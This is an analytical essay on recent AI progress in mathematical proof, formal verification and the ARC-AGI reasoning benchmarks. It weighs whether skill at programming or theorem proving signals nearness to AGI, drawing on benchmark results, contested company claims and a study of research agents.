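Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the best-known benchmark of advanced mathematics, but most of it does not test proof. According to systems-analysis.ru, most of its problems have a final answer that a computer can check, so a model could get the right answer even if its argument had a gap. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

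The 5% score is from the original 50 problems, and the 97.6% score is from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors cannot account for much of the rise, because a perfect system would have scored far above 5% on the original set. But mathematicians already knew the answers to all of these problems, so open problems are a stronger test.

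Many of the open problems come from Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. Lean would not have caught this, because it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

The first important success came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard catalogue of Erdős problems and had exposed the false claim about GPT-5, put his name to a paper verifying the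 disproof. This was the 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Such successes do not show how often a model fails, so Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and important. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. It made two to five attempts at most of the remaining problems and failed each time. As with METR's software tasks, repeated attempts at the same problem mostly had the same result.

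The score of 3% probably understates how well Astra can prove theorems, because the same $300 also had to cover the Lean version. The score also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many in a single release by OpenAI.

The companies' own claims are more ambitious, and mathematicians have confirmed only some of them. Two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) and *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, are the main sources for the status of the most recent claims.

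| Date in 2026 | Claim | Status on 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Lean proof exists; mathematicians believe it, but some question whether it answers the intended problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about a third; many others unverified |
| 26 October | OpenAI: proof of the Kakeya conjecture and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI has published both for experts to examine |
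| 26 October | OpenAI: proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically | Unverified, because OpenAI has withheld the proof |
| 20 November | Alpöge with Claude: proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | Confirmed in Lean |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI: stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Unverified outside the team |

**Navier–Stokes.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI answered that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

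In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has certified only one of them, and not the one in the paper people are trying to read.

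Howlett adds in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. Credit for the proof is also disputed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on the subject, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model got a publishable result on about 9% of the problems. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. The average result used about as much computing as three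 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs.

The most striking result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes in a point on a plane and returns another. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set, all the points where it returns zero have a first coordinate of ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes strays from the usual estimate. OpenAI's model showed that none of these points has a first coordinate above ⅞, which is much weaker than Riemann's conjecture but far beyond anything known before. This was one of the few results that departed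 from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper to make it readable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

**The Riemann Hypothesis.** Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that this statement is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the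 hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still lists the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. There is little reason left to doubt the result.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the unit-distance disproof of what AI can do unaided, though the problem was much harder.

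### Translating mathematics into formal language

Translating prose proofs into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, and until recently AI did it badly. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have translated 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours.

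The start-up Axiom Math then announced a translation of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating it. Independent experts said they were satisfied with the company's translations.

The last task in the bet between Marcus and Brundage is to convert 20 published proofs. Nobody has run that test, but these results suggest that AI would now have a good chance of passing it.

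Translating statements takes less time but is harder to check, because no program can verify that a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. Epoch AI used AI to translate the problems on its list that nobody had yet put into Lean, and Bloom then reviewed each translation. Statements about familiar objects are usually easy to compare with the original. The risk of mistranslation is greater when a new theory needs dozens of new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

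### Choosing what to prove

People chose the problems in all of these results. Erdős posed his over a lifetime, the Clay Mathematics Institute picked the prize problems in 2000, and OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to give its model and which answers to publish.

AI systems do choose statements within a proof. A long argument needs intermediate results, called lemmas, and the prover has to guess which ones will help. A lemma can be judged by whether it helps prove the theorem, but there is no such test for an open question. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank open problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026), and it calls Bloom's choice of 68 problems highly subjective.

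Demis Hassabis has remarked that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks people will keep the creative parts of mathematics while AI does most of the technical grunt work. Both views fit this picture. Tao said this in June 2026, though, and "grunt work" is a poor description of the key steps in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

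There is little direct evidence either way. The companies have mostly tested their models on problems that mathematicians already cared about, because solving those impresses people. A fair test would mix questions posed by AI with questions posed by good mathematicians, hide their origin, and count how many from each source had other mathematicians working on them five years later.

### Inventing definitions

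A good definition lets people ask questions they could not ask before. For example, nobody could ask how the primes are distributed until someone had defined primes.

People who doubt that language models can form new concepts have tried to say what would change their minds. One suggestion is that a model should solve a problem by introducing a new definition that mathematicians find compelling and useful. This is too easy as stated, because a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few of them would probably be new and useful. A sceptic will therefore ask for something more impressive, such as being the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature, or producing useful concepts at the rate and of the quality that a human scientist achieves. This is a reasonable demand, but a qualifier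 like "of the quality" makes the barrier intangible.

Another suggestion is to hide a known concept from a model and see whether it can reinvent it. The concept could be angular momentum, a measure of how much a body is rotating. Developers would train a model on text with every mention of it removed, then set problems in which it is useful. It is hard to decide what else to remove. The modern definition uses an operation on vectors called the cross product, but physicists worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone explicitly developed that operation. Leaving the cross product in would give the model a large hint, but removing it and everything that depends on it may leave little of modern physics to learn from. The experiment would also be very expensive.

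An optimist can reply that new concepts are mostly combinations of old ones, and that models need a better way to find the useful combinations. If so, Lean could help here too, because a researcher could add a proposed definition to Mathlib and measure how much it shortens existing proofs. This test would be automatic and take little compute, so developers could train models on it. It would miss what may be the most important definitions, those that are valuable because they lead to new questions.

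No published AI result is yet a clear example of a useful new definition. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which quotes him, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say what new ideas it offers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the proof's methods. If the proof contains a new concept, mathematicians will also have to work out whether Claude or Alpöge came up with it.

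### By the standard of 2021

AI is now very good at proving statements it is given and at translating proofs into Lean. Nobody has shown that AI can choose important questions or invent useful definitions, and nobody has tested either ability well.

Most readers of Soares in 2021 would have called this the good version. At the time, GPT-f still failed on many theorems that people had already proved. Even in 2026, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, thinks AI improved from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year.

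Professional mathematicians fail at most open problems, and they are usually judged by whether they solve some. The same standard answers a reader in 2021 who might still have objected that AI fails at most of them. Another likely objection is that a computer could succeed by brute force, so only short proofs with real ideas should count. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't answer this objection, because nobody has yet extracted its ideas. The unit-distance disproof is a better answer, because it is 18 pages long and, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has already inspired further work.

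Poor writing is a fairer complaint. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems in OpenAI's release. He found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A human who wrote like that would have trouble getting published, however good the theorems were, but this counts against AI's ability as a mathematician more than its ability to prove theorems.

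In AI research, "theorem proving" has long meant finding proofs of given statements, which is what GPT-f did. On that meaning, good theorem proving has arrived, and premise 3 implies that AGI is very close. A defender of premise 3 could reply that "good" theorem proving always included choosing questions and inventing definitions, but would need evidence from before the results came in that the phrase had this wider meaning. Soares conceded that certain kinds of theorem proving would come just before the end, but he didn't specify which, so his concession can't settle whether he meant what AI can do now.

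## General reasoning

General reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems in any subject, whereas programming and theorem proving are particular kinds of work. Suppose someone watches two people play a board game she has never seen. She is using general reasoning if she works out the rules from their moves, guesses what counts as winning, and then plays a passable game herself.

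Someone who works out how to play an unfamiliar game by watching it is using general reasoning. She would not need it if she had read the rules, because she could rely on knowledge, or if she had played a thousand times, because practised skill would be enough. General reasoning also differs from deduction. Once she knows the rules, she can deduce that a certain move wins in two turns. The proof assistant Lean checks deductions almost perfectly, but it could not work out how to play a game by watching.

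No problem is completely new. A traveller learning an unfamiliar board game, for example, has presumably played others. How new a problem is depends on what the solver has encountered before, and even a language model's developers may not know whether its training data included something similar. This makes general reasoning hard to test in machines.

### A barrier almost by definition

Premise 3 is nearly trivial when applied to general reasoning, though it is a bold claim about programming. An AGI matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and people regularly handle tasks that are new to them, so an AGI must do so too. If a system could handle any unfamiliar problem as well as a capable person, it could presumably learn bookkeeping, contract law and most other office work. Someone who calls general reasoning the last barrier to AGI has therefore said little more than that AGI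 has not arrived, and has not identified what specific ability is missing.

General reasoning is still not the same as AGI. A system trained on almost every task people do might match them with very little general reasoning, at least until the tasks changed. A traveller who could form no lasting memories might work out the board game brilliantly but have to start again the next morning. The claim that general reasoning is a barrier to AGI therefore has some content, because it implies that developers cannot reach AGI by training on one task after another. To check this, researchers need a test of general reasoning that is defined without reference to AGI, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks are the most sustained attempt to provide one.

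### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objected to measuring progress by how well machines play games such as chess, because developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance by writing the solution into the program or supplying unlimited training data.

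He gives the example of a program with a table that lists a vast number of situations from a video game and a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the same move. With a large enough table, it could play any given video game well, but it would be useless at a different game without a new table.

His definition therefore relates skill to what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from what it practised on. It applies only within a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

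Soares's argument conflicts with Chollet's conclusion that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, but Deep Blue had no such ability. The same could be true of systems that program or prove theorems, since developers train them on enormous numbers of automatically checked attempts. On Chollet's definition, an excellent programming system might be no closer to AGI than a chess program is. We could find out only by giving it unfamiliar tasks.

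Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on, and he does not claim that his is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples and a test grid, for which the solver must produce the exact output. The puzzles require no language or schooling. They assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as a basic grasp of small numbers, simple geometry and how things hold together as objects.

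The puzzle below is invented, but its rule comes from one of Chollet's examples. R is a red square, B is a blue square, and a dot is an empty square.

```
First example         Second example      Test

.....     .....       ..R     ...         .B..
R...B  →  ...RB       ...  →  ...         ....  →  ?
.....     .....       ...     ..R         ....
                      ..B     ..B         .RR.
```

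Several rules fit the first example. The red square might move three squares to the right, or to the fourth column, or to the right until it touches blue. In the second example it moves down two squares, which rules out all three. A rule that fits both examples is that red moves towards blue until they touch.

In the test grid, two red squares sit side by side below blue. If they moved separately, only the left one would run into blue. A solver who sees them as one object moves both up two rows, until the left one touches blue, so the second row of the answer is `.RR.` and the rows below it are empty. Copying what happened in the examples is not enough, because neither contains an upward move or a wider shape.

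A computer can also try to solve such puzzles by brute force, testing combinations of operations such as "move" and "recolour" until one fits every example. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles this way.

A correct answer does not prove that the solver has learned the rule. A person who solved this puzzle could solve it again with green and yellow squares. *PotARCin* (2026) investigates whether AI systems that score high on ARC-AGI-1 have learned rules they can reuse in closely related cases.

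### Why there are three versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for about five years. Training larger language models on more text helped little, because each puzzle has its own rule. Scores rose in 2024, when systems began to use much more computation on each puzzle. Some adjusted their parameters using the puzzle's own examples, and one of these reached 53.5% on the private test set. OpenAI's o1 and o3 wrote long chains of reasoning before answering.

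ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 because the new systems were beating the first version. It kept the format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *GPT-5.6 Series* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

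ARC Prize suspects that such gains come partly from practice. The puzzle files represent each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, though not necessarily the private ones.

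The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the benchmark's style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle in the private set would be of a kind new to the model, even if the model had never seen that particular puzzle.

Version 3, released in March 2026, therefore changed the format. It consists of 135 small computer games. Only 25 are public, and ARC Prize deliberately made the others different from them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

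The score depends on how many actions a system needs on each level compared with a typical successful human player. The ratio is squared, so if the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%, so a system that tries everything until something works scores almost nothing.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but many individual attempts failed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

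### Two scores for one model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing within six months.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

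The first figure is a revised score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best launch score of 0.37%, when ARC Prize used the second-best of ten human players as its baseline. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to a player near the median and published new scores.

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses kept different amounts of information between steps. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had complained in July that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised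 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Poor reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of what Astra missed in the standard harness, since the same model solved nearly everything when it kept its earlier thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with its memory preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

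However, TNW's title goes too far. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings in OpenAI's test, even though ARC Prize designed the games in that test to be easier than those it used to test Astra. Most of the difference must come from the model.

Some harnesses supply part of the solution. One that Duke University researchers built for ARC-AGI-3 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Astra's second test used general settings of this kind.

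Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But human players, unlike models in that harness, could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people. That score is not evidence of continual learning, because each game is short and the model does not have to remember it months later.

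### Efficiency and practice

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra, running at maximum effort with its memory preserved, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Efficiency can be measured in money as well as actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

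Practice before the test is a bigger uncertainty. Chollet's definition takes it into account, but outsiders do not know how many similar games Astra had played in training. There is some reason to suspect such practice in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on this genre of game would explain the pattern, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

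The same doubt applies to Astra. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in April 2026 that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of knowledge and where training can give them exact feedback, while human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's result is strong evidence against that view if it had hardly practised on games like these, but is what the paper would predict if it had practised on thousands. Testing Astra on a new set of private games in a very different style would help to settle the question.

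### What the scores mean

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 and quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Neither statement is a claim that Astra is an AGI. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) noted on 28 October that the scores leave open whether Astra meets that standard.

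ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but declines to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the whole approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra is an AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). One task in his bet with Brundage is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, which is similar to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's games are far simpler than most commercial ones, so Astra's score does not settle whether it can do this. OpenAI offers slightly better evidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, Sol could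 have read a great deal about the original game.

ARC Prize's refusal resembles other cases of the AI effect, but it is consistent with the warning ARC Prize gave at launch that saturation would not prove AGI. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The scores then improved extremely fast, and ARC Prize began to plan harder tests. The launch warning follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails at one such skill is not an AGI, but success at one set of games leaves all the other skills untested. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target".

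ARC-AGI-1 counts against premise 2 as Soares stated it, because it already existed when he wrote in 2021. It was a definite test that needed no qualifier such as "good", most people could do it, and the best program in the 2020 competition had solved only about a fifth of it. General reasoning had a tangible test at the time, even if few people treated it as the barrier to AGI.

Later events support him more. Machines came close to perfect scores on all three versions, and each time the designers concluded that something else was missing. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. It has not yet published a test of either, so this part of the gap is intangible again for now.

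Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems require different abilities, and these can conflict. The rapid change in young children's minds lets them learn quickly and flexibly but makes them poor at long-term planning. She thinks similar limits apply to machines.

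Chollet partly agrees. He regards human intelligence as highly specialised, and points out that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He uses "general" to mean only general across the tasks humans can do. Unlike Gopnik, he thinks a single measure of learning efficiency is useful within that range.

Gopnik's example shows that two abilities can conflict in one brain at one age. The conflict may matter less for a machine, which can run with different settings for different jobs. Even if she is right that there is no single general ability, AGI as defined here would still be possible, because a system could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks by having many separate abilities. But general reasoning could not then be the last barrier to AGI. Machines would have many gaps, as Carlsmith argued,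 and developers might close them years apart.

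## Whether being good at one of these tasks is close to general intelligence

If different problems require different abilities, a machine could become an excellent programmer and still be unable to run a shop. Premise 3 implies that this gap will not last long, if it appears at all. Soares placed good programming and good theorem proving very close to AGI but did not say in what sense they are close, and there are at least three possibilities.

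- *Construction*: a system that programs or proves theorems well enough could build whatever else is missing, up to an AGI.
- *Common ability*: the same underlying ability produces good programming, good mathematics and most other cognitive work, so a machine that does one of them well can do nearly all of them.
- *Timing*: the abilities may be unrelated, but machines will acquire them at about the same time.

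The claim about timing is the weakest. Either of the other two claims would help explain it, but it could be true even if both were false.

### AI-completeness

AI researchers call a task *AI-complete* if they think a machine would need general intelligence to do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s, long before Soares wrote about tasks of this kind. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he suggested that solving any one such problem would solve all the others.

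Montalvo based the term on NP-completeness, a concept from computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, although finding one may take an extremely long time. One such problem is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A simple program can turn the map into a list of statements, such as "France is red", and rules, such as "France and Spain are not both red". Deciding which statements are true, without breaking a rule, then gives a colouring of the map. Computer scientists have proved that every problem in NP can be converted quickly into rules of this kind, so a fast method for satisfying the rules would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be quickly converted into it.

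Nobody has proved anything similar about AI tasks, so calling one AI-complete is only a guess about how hard it is. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a definition on the same pattern, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a fast algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it. Applying the definition would require an exact statement of each problem, and no one has one for managing staff or holding a good conversation. The conversion would also have to be simple. If it takes a clever person to turn the running of a café into a programming exercise, that person has done part of the work that was supposed to need general intelligence.

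Many of these guesses were wrong. Machine translation seemed to require an understanding of the world. For example, to translate "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too small" into French, a program must use a feminine pronoun if the suitcase was too small and a masculine one if the trophy was. LLMs now translate such sentences easily, but they can also do many other things, so a defender of AI-completeness might say that translation did arrive with something fairly general. Image recognition is a clearer counterexample, because programs learned to label photographs without learning to do anything else. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but Deep Blue won without it.

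Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard* (2022) revived the idea under a new name, partly to stop people from assuming that more data would solve everything. Its candidates included inventing calculus from first principles, creating AI, and tutoring language learners in speech that becomes simpler when they falter. In a footnote, it said that AI could turn a programmer's comments into code but that turning tickets (the requests and bug reports in a project's task list) into code felt AGI-hard, and asked why. Agents now resolve many tickets, but they do not reliably do what the ticket's writer meant. A sceptic in 2022 could have defined success as either resolving tickets or reliably doing what their writers meant.

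### Whether a good programmer could write an AGI

The construction claim resembles a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His argument starts from a machine that is already general, so it gives no reason to think that a machine good only at programming could design better machines.

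Suppose a company asks a system that programs as well as its best engineers to write an AGI. The system would have to:

1. decide what the finished program must be able to do, and how to test it;
2. think of a design that might work;
3. write the code, obtain data and computing power, and run experiments;
4. judge from the results whether the design is worth pursuing;
5. revise the design or drop it, and repeat until a program passes the test.

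Good programming covers most of the third step, and the rest is research. The core code of a modern language model is only a few hundred lines long, and an excellent programmer in 1990 could have written it within days from a description, but the description, the computing power and the training text did not exist yet. The first step is also unsolved, since there is no accepted test of AGI. Roitblat calls general intelligence an ill-structured problem, meaning one with no fixed set of possible moves and no reliable way to tell whether a move brings the solution closer.

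A defender of premise 3 could define "good programming" to include research. That makes the construction claim much more plausible, but turns it into a claim about AI research, which most good programmers cannot do.

Theorem proving could lead to AGI only if somebody restated the problem of building AGI as a theorem. This works well for some practical problems. A school can use a prover to show that there is a timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once, and a proof that gives the timetable solves the school's problem. The equivalent for AGI might be "There is a program below a certain length that scores at least 95% on this test." Without the length limit, a huge table of stored answers would satisfy the statement.

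Writing that statement requires putting the test into formal language, which is easy for multiplication but not for running a café. A proof that a menu will make a profit has to assume what customers will buy, and if that assumption is wrong, the café can go bankrupt even if the proof has no errors. The prover would then have to name the program. In the proof about even numbers, the only line that took thought was the one that named *a* + *b*. Here the corresponding line would contain the entire AGI, so the restated problem would be as hard as the original.

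### Agents with a real research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps of research that programming skill doesn't cover. It gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not find the answers online. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, graphics chips for experiments and full access to the web, and it had to write a paper good enough for such a conference. For each paper, one of its original authors then reviewed the agent's version.

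Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The paper that scored 1 was about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The question was how to detect that new data differs from what such a model can handle. The agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left but never looked for a seventh. Instead, it argued in the paper that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

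The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers for criticism. The built-in reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, for many of the same reasons that human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent spent its credit in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had similar faults.

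This is some of the most direct evidence against the construction claim, though it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, and stronger models have come out since. But the faults were basic enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

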